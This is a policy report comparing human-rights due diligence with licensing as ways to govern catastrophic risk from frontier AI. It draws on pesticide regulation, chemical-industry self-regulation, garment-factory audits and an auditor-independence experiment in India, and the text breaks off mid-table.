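# Human-rights due diligence or licensing: two models for controlling catastrophic AI risk

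## What due diligence and licensing each require

Human-rights due diligence and ex ante licensing are two ways of controlling businesses whose activities can hurt people. Human-rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting the harm it does or is linked to. The company decides for itself when it has done enough. Ex ante licensing forbids an activity or product until a public authority has approved it. Governments apply it to nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines, sometimes calling it certification or approval. Both have become models for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

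The two models differ in who judges whether the activity is safe enough, when, and against what standard, and in what happens if nobody has judged it.

### One pesticide under both models

Polo is a pesticide that the Swiss company Syngenta sells in India. In 2017 dozens of Indian farmers and farm workers were seriously poisoned in connection with its use and two died, according to ECCHR's *Landmark Legal Case* (2025), a statement by a Berlin legal organisation that supports the victims. Syngenta denies the link and has said there is "absolutely no evidence" that Polo was responsible. Polo cannot legally be sold in Switzerland or the European Union (EU).

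The EU regulates pesticides under *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Its chapter *Plant Protection Products* opens by banning the sale or use of any pesticide that the member state concerned has not authorised. To get authorisation, a manufacturer first submits studies of the active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest. One member state evaluates them on behalf of the others, the European Food Safety Authority reviews the science independently, and the European Commission decides whether to approve the substance. Member states then rule on each finished product, because formulations, crops and climates differ. The manufacturer has to show a clear benefit for crops and no harmful effect on human or animal health, and protecting health takes priority over improving the harvest. Approvals expire, and a renewal lasts at most 15 years.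 The Commission can withdraw an approval early if the substance no longer meets the criteria. Polo has no authorisation, so no farmer in the EU can lawfully spray it, regardless of what caused the poisonings in India.

For due diligence the main text is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles a company should assess the harm it may do, act on the findings, track the results and report on them. It should start as early as possible, and in any case before a step such as a product launch. The company's own staff make the assessment, with outside experts if the company wants them and after consulting the people at risk. The standard is one of proportion: the measures should match the severity of the possible harm, which depends on its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. The Guiding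 Principles do not make the sale wait for anyone's consent. (India registers pesticides under a law of its own, the Insecticides Act of 1968, so due diligence is not the only control on the Indian market.)

Outsiders get involved by filing complaints. In September 2020 five organisations took the Polo case to the Swiss National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, both sides accepted mediation but reached no agreement, and in June 2022 the office recommended that Syngenta review its customer complaint process in India. The office never decided whether Polo had poisoned the 51 farmers in the complaint because, according to the monitoring network OECD Watch, discussing the question could seriously prejudice Syngenta's position in a lawsuit in Basel.

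Two widows and a survivor filed that suit in June 2021, under Swiss product liability law. In June 2025, almost eight years after the poisonings, the Basel court decided to begin assessing the evidence that the victims had used Polo. It had not yet ruled on the merits.

### Duties, timing and the burden of proof

Lawyers call the two kinds of duty at issue here obligations of conduct and obligations of result. An obligation of conduct requires reasonable efforts, and a company can meet it even if harm follows. An obligation of result requires a company to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, however much effort it makes. The International Court of Justice relied on this distinction in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, states owe best efforts on matters such as cooperating to develop cleaner technology,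 which is an obligation of conduct, but they must adopt national climate policies, which is an obligation of result. The required result can be quite modest, since a state can be obliged to adopt a climate policy without being obliged to reduce warming.

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct. *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which the EU amended in February 2026, made due diligence binding on some large companies. The directive's preamble describes the main duties as "obligations of means", another name for obligations of conduct, and adds that companies need not guarantee that harm will never occur. The poisoning of fifty-one farmers, for example, would therefore not prove a breach unless someone also showed that the company had neglected measures it should have taken.

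Licensing includes a narrow obligation of result, which is to have authorisation. A company that sells an unauthorised pesticide has broken the law, however careful it was and even if nobody falls ill. The obligation does not require the company to guarantee that an authorised product will never hurt anyone.

Due diligence and licensing can each combine ex ante control, which works before an activity begins, with ex post control, which works after harm or a breach of the rules. A company that does its due diligence properly looks ahead, so its own control is ex ante, but control by anyone else comes later. Under licensing, a public authority decides before the activity begins, and ex post control can remain as well. EU pesticide law, for instance, leaves the manufacturer's civil and criminal liability in place after authorisation.

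That combination is a choice, and American law now provides an example of the alternative. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that people who blame the weedkiller Roundup for their cancer cannot sue its maker in state courts over the lack of a cancer warning. Roundup's German owner, Bayer, had by then paid around $11 billion to settle roughly 100,000 cases, and more than 60,000 claims were still active, DW reported. Bayer maintains that the product does not cause cancer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), the court based its ruling on federal pesticide law, under which a federal agency approves a pesticide and its label before sale. A licence can therefore remove a legal remedy even as it protects the public, and a fair comparison of the two models has to count both effects.

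The burden of proof determines whether a company must show that its activity is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. EU pesticide law puts the burden on industry, while in the Basel case it falls on two widows and a survivor. The Guiding Principles lie between the two. They expect companies to "know and show" that they respect human rights, but a company that shows very little does not lose the right to sell. The burden matters most when evidence is thin, because whoever carries it then loses. In the Polo case, thin evidence has so far worked against the farmers in India and against the product in the EU.

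### Rules on technology, performance and management

Once a company knows who carries the burden, it still needs to know what to do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides the most useful scheme for this, sorting rules by the stage of a company's work at which government steps in.

- **Technology-based rules** apply to the company's actions. The government names the equipment or the procedure, such as a particular type of valve.
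- **Performance-based rules** apply to outputs. The government sets a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, say, and the company finds its own way of staying under it.
- **Management-based rules** apply to planning. The company must identify its hazards, decide how to control them, and check whether the controls work, but the government fixes neither the controls nor the level of safety.

Performance-based rules are also called outcome-based rules, and management-based rules are also called process-based rules. The rest of this report uses the terms "outcome-based" and "process-based."

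American chemical safety law is a good example of process-based regulation. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for ways to prevent such disasters. The rule they adopted in 1992 requires companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures, certify them every year and hold a compliance audit every three years. Other process-based rules require less. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less of them, but not to follow the plans.

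Coglianese and Lazer also worked out when each type of rule should succeed. Technology-based rules suit an industry whose companies are similar and whose methods change slowly, because one good solution then fits them all. Outcome-based rules suit problems where the government can measure the output at reasonable cost. If neither condition holds, the case for process-based rules is strong, since companies know far more than the government about their own risks. But companies may lack the will to use that knowledge for the public's benefit, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that process-based rules deliver their advantages only if regulators can get companies to plan seriously and then carry out the plans.

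Due diligence is process-based through and through. Licensing does not appear in the scheme at all, and there is a reason for that.

### Why licensing is not outcome-based

An authority grants a licence before any outcome exists, so the common contrast between "process-based" due diligence and "outcome-based" licensing is misleading. EU officials approve a pesticide when, based on laboratory studies, exposure estimates and field trials, they do not expect it to have harmful effects. In other industries the authority also examines the company's design, construction and management, which is evidence about process. Nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical safety targets, but before operation begins they can only compare those targets with calculations.

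A licence is better understood as a way of enforcing rules than as a type of rule. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, treats permits and licences as a compliance strategy, alongside inspections and penalties. An authority can make a licence depend on a named technology, a measured level of performance or a sound management plan. A process-based rule can come with or without a licence. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators sometimes insist on approving a company's plan in advance and sometimes don't. American meat processors, for example, must have a food safety plan but don't need approval for it.

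In the National Academies' scheme, liability is outcome-based, since the company may do as it likes but pays if the harm occurs. This category is narrower than the everyday sense of the term, which also covers measurable limits like the exposure limit above. The National Academies consider liability inadequate on its own for catastrophes, because managers may believe that the accident will never happen and bankruptcy caps what a company can pay.

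Regulators' own vocabulary causes some of the confusion. Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who worked on the National Academies report, wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) that process-based rules are "sometimes mislabeled as 'performance-based'". They also pointed out that true outcome-based rules are hard to write for disasters because a company cannot easily show that it has reduced the frequency of an event that almost never happens.

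### The default

Most of the other differences between the two models are smaller than they seem. Due diligence can include independent experts, and licensing authorities rely heavily on studies that the applicant supplies. Due diligence should begin before a product launch, and licensing authorities keep reviewing products after approving them. Both models can be based on evidence about process.

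The two models differ more clearly in their defaults. Due diligence lets a company proceed until somebody shows harm, while licensing requires it to show that its activity is safe before it starts. If officials are slow, studies are inconclusive or experts disagree, the company can therefore go ahead under due diligence but not under licensing.

A law that permits products by default lets dangerous ones stay in use while people argue about the evidence, as Polo has. Requiring authorisation first delays useful products, and people who would have benefited go without in the meantime. EU legislators were clearly concerned about such delays, because they set strict deadlines for officials and, for a transitional period, allowed provisional authorisations when a decision was late through no fault of the applicant. They also let companies use unauthorised pesticides for research and development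 under separate rules. That exemption is sensible for pesticides because the danger comes from using them in fields, but a similar exemption for AI would leave a large gap if a system could become dangerous in the laboratory.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable irreversible damage, either because people lose control of it or because someone uses it as a weapon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a licensing scheme for frontier models based on the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. Developers would need approval both to train a model and to release it. The paper argues that governments have usually acted after a disaster, as when the United States created its aviation regulator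 in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, but that there may be no second chance with AI more capable than people.

The borrowed models may not fit AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It collects critics' objections that AI has uses across the whole economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops fast and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which policies would fail for AI.

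Frontier AI seems to clearly meet Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for process-based rules, because the technology changes too quickly for a fixed list of methods and nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has not happened. Such rules are compatible with licensing as well as due diligence, since a government can require a developer to have a safety plan and also forbid it to proceed until an authority has accepted the plan. The main question in choosing between the models is whether catastrophic AI risk calls for that approval. The answer depends largely on whether an authority could judge the evidence better than the developer can.

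Frontier AI developers already publish safety frameworks describing which dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. Many began doing so voluntarily. The Guiding Principles were voluntary too, and EU legislators built on them thirteen years later, in 2024, when they made due diligence binding. Preparing the law may have taken that long, or voluntary promises may have helped companies avoid one in the meantime.

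## How human-rights due diligence works

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed the Guiding Principles over six years as the UN Secretary-General's special representative for business and human rights. Principles 17 to 21 cover due diligence, and Principle 22 covers remedy, or putting right harm that has already happened. The OECD arranges the same material in six steps and counts the company's policy commitment as the first.

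Human-rights due diligence concerns risks to other people, unlike the older business practice of due diligence, in which a buyer protects itself by checking a company it may acquire. According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 17, a company can include human-rights due diligence in its ordinary risk management only if the process looks beyond risks to the company itself.

### The six steps

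| OECD step (Guiding Principles) | What goes in | What the company decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed (15, 16) | Human-rights standards, expert advice | Its policy, and who is responsible for it | A public commitment |
| 2. Identify and assess (17, 18) | Expert knowledge, consultation with people at risk, complaints | Which harms are possible, how it is involved, which to tackle first | A ranked list of risks |
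| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate (19) | The ranked list | Which measures to take, and whether to stop | A plan with staff and a budget |
| 4. Track (20) | Indicators, feedback from inside and outside | Whether the measures work | Corrections to the plan |
| 5. Communicate (21) | Findings and results | What to publish, and in what form | Reports |
| 6. Remedy (22) | Complaints, evidence of harm | Whether it caused or contributed to the harm, and what to offer | Apologies, compensation, changes in practice |

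The company makes every decision in the third column, but the Guiding Principles constrain how. Its most senior level has to approve the policy. Staff should consult the people at risk directly, allowing for language and other barriers, and turn to independent experts or human-rights defenders where that is impossible. They should repeat the assessment periodically for as long as the activity lasts.

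A company that could do severe harm should also report formally, with enough information for readers to judge whether its response was adequate. Independent verification is optional, though according to the commentary it can make a report more credible.

All of these constraints concern procedure, and none of them fixes how much harm is too much.

### How severity orders the work

A company can rarely deal with every harm at once, so it has to rank them. The OECD uses AI systems to illustrate the three parts of severity.

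- **Scale** is how grave the harm is. A system that helps to set prison sentences can do harm of great scale.
- **Scope** is how far the harm reaches, for example how many people it affects. Biased recommendations that lead a welfare office to cancel aid for thousands of families have a wide scope.
- **Irremediability** is the limit on restoring people to the position they were in before. A chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user can do harm that nobody can reverse.

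Under Principle 24, a company starts with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed. It judges severity relative to the other harms it has identified, so the same harm could come first at one company and fifth at another.

The OECD ranks harms by likelihood as well as severity but gives no formula for combining them. It says a company facing one unlikely but very severe harm and one frequent but milder harm should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". Two sensible companies could easily disagree about which harm that is.

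The ranking only sets the order in which a company addresses harms. Even for the harm ranked first, the company may have no rule for deciding whether to go ahead.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in the harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement, and the OECD has written a scenario for each.

A company causes harm when its own activity produces the harm. In the OECD's scenario, a developer trains a generative model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model then leaks the data in its answers. The developer has to stop the harm and remedy it.

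A company contributes to harm when its activities combine with someone else's to produce it, or when it substantially facilitates or encourages harm by someone else. The OECD describes a company that sells worker-monitoring software to a warehouse operator that has reportedly been fined for union busting. The operator uses the software to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller has contributed because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the customer's record indicated a risk. Suppose instead that a university buys the software for a study of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed, since it had no reason to expect harm from the stated purpose or the customer.

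A company that contributes to harm has to stop contributing and remedy its share of the damage. It should also use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct.

Direct linkage is the weakest connection. A business relationship connects the company's products, services or operations to a harm that the company neither caused nor contributed to. The OECD's example is a developer of a skin cancer detector that buys its training images from a supplier. The supplier's workers label graphic pictures all day, many report damage to their mental health, and their employer offers no support. The developer should press the supplier to improve, look for more leverage if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if nothing works. It does not have to provide a remedy itself. If it keeps buying the images and does nothing, it may become a contributor to the harm.

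The warehouse and university cases differ in what the seller could have foreseen, so in principle a company can't escape responsibility by refusing to look for risks. In practice, though, the company is the first to classify its own involvement, and Principle 22 calls for remedy where companies "identify that they have caused or contributed to" harm.

### When harm follows careful effort

Legal scholars have disagreed about what "due diligence" means. Suppose a chemical company assesses its risks, maintains its plant well and listens to its neighbours, but a leak still injures them. Whether the company owes them anything depends on which meaning applies.

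*The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* (Bonnitcha and McCorquodale, 2017) finds two meanings of the term in the Principles. One is a management process, the kind that business people know from acquisitions. The other is a standard of conduct, which lawyers trace back to Roman law. A Roman was liable for accidental harm if he had been less careful than a prudent head of a household, and the modern law of negligence grew out of that idea. Principles 17 to 21 describe a process, but Ruggie's introduction to them states that companies "should act with due diligence to avoid infringing the rights of others", which sounds like a standard of conduct.

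The two meanings have different consequences for the injured neighbours. If a company only has to run the process, the chemical company has met its obligation and can treat the leak as bad luck. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale consider this view mistaken but common. They cite a 2012 guide from the oil and gas industry that called due diligence good industry practice and did not mention any responsibility to provide a remedy.

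If due diligence is a standard of conduct that limits the company's responsibility, the company owes a remedy only if it was careless. Astrid Sanders, another legal scholar, reads the Guiding Principles roughly this way. The neighbours would then have to argue about the quality of the maintenance, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

Bonnitcha and McCorquodale reject both results. They argue that a company is responsible for any harm it does, whether or not it was at fault, and that the standard of conduct matters only for harm done by third parties. They cite Principle 13, under which companies should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm but only "seek to prevent" harm to which they are merely linked. They also argue that it would have been wrong to make the victims of the Bhopal disaster prove that Union Carbide had neglected its safety systems. International law similarly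 holds a state responsible for its own human-rights violations regardless of how careful it was, but for abuses by private persons only if it failed to take reasonable steps against them.

Ruggie and John Sherman, his former senior legal adviser, replied in a paper with the same main title, *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles* (Ruggie and Sherman, 2017). They deny that there is any confusion to clear up. They argue that the Guiding Principles rest on a social norm and define due diligence for their own purposes, so rules made for states are irrelevant. In their experience, companies find due diligence difficult because supply chains are complex, not because they misunderstand the term.

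Ruggie and Sherman hold that a company's duty to remedy harm depends on how it was involved, not on whether it did its due diligence. They quote the commentary on Principle 22, under which a company that does unforeseen harm "even with the best policies and practices" should still help put things right. They object that, under Bonnitcha and McCorquodale's rule, a company that did its due diligence but failed to foresee the harm would owe nothing. That objection is fair only for harm done by third parties. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue that a company does owe a remedy for harm it causes itself, even if it did its due diligence, as Ruggie and Sherman acknowledge earlier in their reply.

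Both sides therefore agree that the chemical company owes its neighbours a remedy, however careful it was. Their views on third parties are also close, since the Guiding Principles do not require a company to remedy harm to which it is only linked. Neither side has much evidence about confusion. Bonnitcha and McCorquodale rely on an industry guide and an analysis of thirty large companies' statements, while Ruggie and Sherman rely mainly on their own work with companies and others.

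Due diligence combines an obligation of conduct with a stricter duty to remedy any harm the company causes or contributes to, regardless of its efforts to prevent that harm. But the duty to remedy applies only after people have been hurt, and the Guiding Principles do not make it legally binding.

### A model that could help someone make a weapon

In February 2026 the OECD applied its six steps to AI in the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance builds on the work of a group of more than 100 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, according to OECD staff. In *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Petterson describes it as the only government-backed framework for the whole AI value chain, from suppliers of data and chips to the businesses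 that use the finished systems.

The OECD lists four objectives: to support innovation, investment and growth by clarifying how companies can find and address harm, to help companies navigate the many existing AI frameworks, to make those frameworks more consistent, and to give them a common reference point. It also argues that companies with a reputation for responsibility will find it easier to raise money and enter foreign markets.

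Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The general steps in the guidance apply to this case, although the guidance does not work through one like it.

Much depends on what the developer did before the test. It should have put senior managers in charge of AI risks and given the board overall responsibility, as part of embedding due diligence in its management. The OECD also suggests that companies set "risk-tolerance thresholds", which sort risks into low, medium and high and trigger a response. It does not supply the thresholds, and setting them is only one of its "practical examples", which it says are not an exhaustive checklist and do not suit every situation.

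In the second step, the developer assesses what it has found. The OECD's examples of high-risk uses, drawn from EU law and a G7 code of conduct, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop. The developer should therefore examine the finding more closely, consulting experts outside the team that built the model and considering dangers that exist before release, such as theft of the model or misuse by the developer's staff.

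The developer then has to classify its involvement. If it released the model without safeguards and someone used it to build a weapon, it would probably have contributed to the harm, because its own test had made the misuse foreseeable. The parallel with the monitoring software is imperfect, though, because the model isn't designed for making weapons. The risk ranks at or near the top in severity, which is judged by scale, scope and irremediability. The developer itself also estimates the likelihood, which is much harder to judge.

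In the third step, the developer can choose from many measures, such as training a weaker model, filtering dangerous answers, checking customers' identities, releasing the model in stages or withholding it. It should also secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. When choosing, it may weigh each measure against other risks and the benefits of deployment.

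The OECD's strongest advice is that when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, a developer should stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. A dangerous ability discovered in a test may not meet either condition, so the developer could decide that this advice does not yet apply. If a developer suspends a model, the OECD recommends a "high bar" for bringing it back and extensive testing, ideally with outsiders.

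Under the guidance, the developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is judging thresholds it set, tests it arranged and safeguards it chose. The OECD expects developers to keep improving, and describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement".

After release, the developer tracks how well the safeguards work and checks whether risks it once accepted are still acceptable. It can review these internally or hire an outside auditor. It publishes the significant risks, the measures it has taken and details of its evaluations, but can withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality and security. If the model contributes to an attack, the developer should help restore the victims to their previous position as far as possible. When victims have died, the remaining remedies are compensation for their families, an apology and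 a guarantee that it will not happen again, which could include shutting the model down.

The developer does not need anyone's permission at any step. Governments can supply information about risks, receive reports of incidents and help coordinate an industry-wide response, but they do not approve the release. The guidance leaves national law in place, and the OECD calls obeying that law a company's first obligation, so a country that required a licence could still enforce that requirement. Without such a law, the developer could follow all six steps and release the model whenever its own managers judged it ready.

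### What critics wanted from the AI guidance

OECD Watch spent two years lobbying for stronger OECD guidance and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the OECD did not list AI's many possible harms to human rights, workers, the environment and society, or give detailed examples of them. It also wanted the OECD to address repressive governments that misuse AI, and to state what other AI standards lack, especially on remedy and on consulting the people affected. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it covers aspects of due diligence that many other laws and standards miss, and recommends that campaigners cite it in complaints.

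TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, made a similar criticism in its statement *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* (2026), complaining that members had expected concrete actions and clear examples. The OECD itself uses the term "risk-agnostic" and explains that it wanted the guidance to remain useful as knowledge about AI's risks changes.

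That is a reasonable aim for a technology that changes quickly, but the developer in the weapon example learns only that weapons are a high-risk use, not how much help is too much or which safeguards would be enough. The longer list of harms that OECD Watch wanted might help companies notice dangers they would otherwise miss, but they would still not know when to stop.

### What happens when a company fails

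The OECD's recommendations are voluntary, and the OECD keeps them separate from questions of legal liability. Ignoring them is not in itself illegal, unless a law such as the EU directive makes due diligence binding, but a company that does so may lose customers, investors or its reputation. Victims can also sue under ordinary law, as the Polo claimants did in Basel. According to the United Nations commentary, due diligence may help companies defend themselves in court, but they should not assume that it will "automatically and fully absolve" them.

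Victims can also complain to the company. Principle 29 recommends that companies set up or join grievance mechanisms, which can settle problems early and reveal patterns that the company's own assessment missed. These mechanisms should not block access to the courts. The commentary on the Guiding Principles lists obstacles victims can face in court, including legal costs, a shortage of lawyers and companies' advantage in money and information.

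The OECD's standards have their own complaints route through National Contact Points, the type of office that handled the Polo complaint. According to the OECD, any person or organisation can bring a case about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the office in a country where the company operates or is based. The office offers mediation or conciliation, must publish a final statement when the case ends, and may add recommendations. TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching note for business and law schools, reports that contact points have assessed and criticised companies' due diligence in various cases.

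Published criticism can embarrass a company and give campaigners and investors something to cite. But mediation requires both sides to agree, and a contact point cannot fine a company, award damages or take a product off the market. The Polo complainants waited 21 months for a recommendation.

Before outsiders could complain about the weapon finding, they would have to know about it. The developer has good reason to keep the details secret, since publishing them could help someone build the weapon. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from judging whether the safeguards were adequate.

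## What outside checking adds to self-assessment

The developer in the weapon example largely checks its own work. Chemical companies, garment factories and oil platform operators once had much of the same freedom, and later faced outside checks of varying strength. Much of the evidence on those checks concerns pollution, because researchers can measure it every year, whereas a disaster may not happen for decades.

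### Companies that assess themselves

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* scores around 100 companies in food and agriculture, clothing, extractives, electronics and car manufacturing out of 100 for their human-rights due diligence. In the latest edition, the oil companies Eni and Repsol and the consumer goods company Unilever got full marks. The averages are much lower, at 34.1 for US companies and 51.8 for companies from Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and France (Cole, 2026, *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*).

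Four in five companies have raised their overall score since the previous edition, but they have done more on paper than in practice. Boards at 75% of companies now review human-rights strategy, up from 47%, yet only 10% of companies examine whether the risks come from their own business model. 87% write human rights into their supplier contracts, while 39% commit to purchasing practices that would make those contracts easier to honour. Cole reports that in a broader benchmark of 2,000 companies, fewer than 7% identify, assess and act on human-rights risks in their supply chains. Most companies also failed to include the people at risk in their due diligence, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023 Insights Report* (2023).

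These scores rest largely on what companies publish about their own procedures. A company can raise its score by documenting more, and the score doesn't measure whether fewer people were harmed.

The American chemical industry provides better evidence on harm. In 1989, five years after Bhopal, its trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme is process-based. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, its codes require managers to take steps such as assessing accident risks and writing an emergency plan, but set no level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the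 approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. For each plant, they added up the reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what a plant of that size and type would normally release.

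The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers, and they did not catch up. In the simplest comparison, members improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members, on a scale whose standard deviation is about 0.4. This small gap loses statistical significance in a model that controls for fixed differences between companies. That model estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

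The whole industry did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. From 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have measured their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members and could explain part of the result.

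Responsible Care has a better record on accidents than on emissions. Statistical estimates for 1988 to 2001 indicate that membership prevented either 0.66 or 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Self-interest could explain the difference between accidents and emissions, since an explosion damages the company's own plant while emissions mostly harm other people.

### Plans required by law

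Fourteen US states, including Massachusetts, required companies to draw up plans for reducing toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in those states with plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place.

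This is the most encouraging result for process-based rules, since companies seem to have acted on plans that nobody forced them to carry out. Having to look for waste may have helped them find savings they had overlooked. But states did not adopt these laws at random. A state whose voters care about pollution may pass a planning law and also put pressure on its factories in other ways, and a comparison between states can't fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of that other pressure.

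Bennear's data, like King and Lenox's, come from the companies' own reports to the government. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the figures. A fall in reported pollution may therefore reflect either a real reduction or worse reporting.

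### Audits that the company pays for

An external audit should solve that problem, because someone outside the company checks its claims. From 2005, Responsible Care required outside certification. Andrew King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful voluntary programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

Certification does not seem to have made this programme more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant difference between members' plants and others in how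 accidents changed. Neither result rules out a small benefit. A likely reason for the lack of a clear effect is that the programme's codes set no level of emissions or accidents, so certifiers had little to check except the company's management system.

Certificates have failed more dramatically in the garment industry. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Only weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA relied on an inspection by a local partner. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but a safety certificate should mean that workers can escape a fire, whatever its cause.

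Seven months later, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,130 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026). Auditors had visited at least two of the garment factories inside. They had checked working conditions but not whether the structure could bear the weight of the extra storeys and machinery.

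The two audits went wrong for different reasons. The standard used at Ali Enterprises in Karachi covered fire safety, but the auditors passed a factory that should have failed. At Rana Plaza, the fatal danger was outside the audit's scope, so even honest auditors could have missed it. Making auditors more independent addresses the first problem, but it would not have saved anyone at Rana Plaza without a wider audit scope as well.

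### The Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh did both. Clothing brands and trade unions signed it in May 2013, weeks after the collapse, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands funded a common body in proportion to their purchases from Bangladesh, and that body employed or hired the engineers. Factories could not choose their inspectors. The engineers inspected specifically for fire, electrical and structural safety, and the Accord published the results for each factory.

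By the autumn of 2014 they had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, or roughly 70 per factory. They judged some buildings too weak to occupy. Many of these factories supplied brands that had run their own audits for years, which suggests how much the brands' auditors had missed or never looked for.

The Accord was also legally binding. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2016 they brought two cases. Both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million. When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed around 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections.

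Nobody can say precisely how many lives this saved, because a group of mostly North American brands ran a rival inspection scheme at the same time, the government tightened its own controls, and there was no comparable set of uninspected factories. The count of repairs is still better evidence than a benchmark score, since a new fire door or a strengthened column is a physical change that makes a building safer. The Accord introduced independent inspectors, publication and the threat of arbitration together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

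### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on auditor independence, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit an annual audit. The scheme looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

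However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

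- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

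Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the other plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. Dishonest reporting shows up as a cluster of readings just below the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was as follows.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid centrally |
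|---|---|---|
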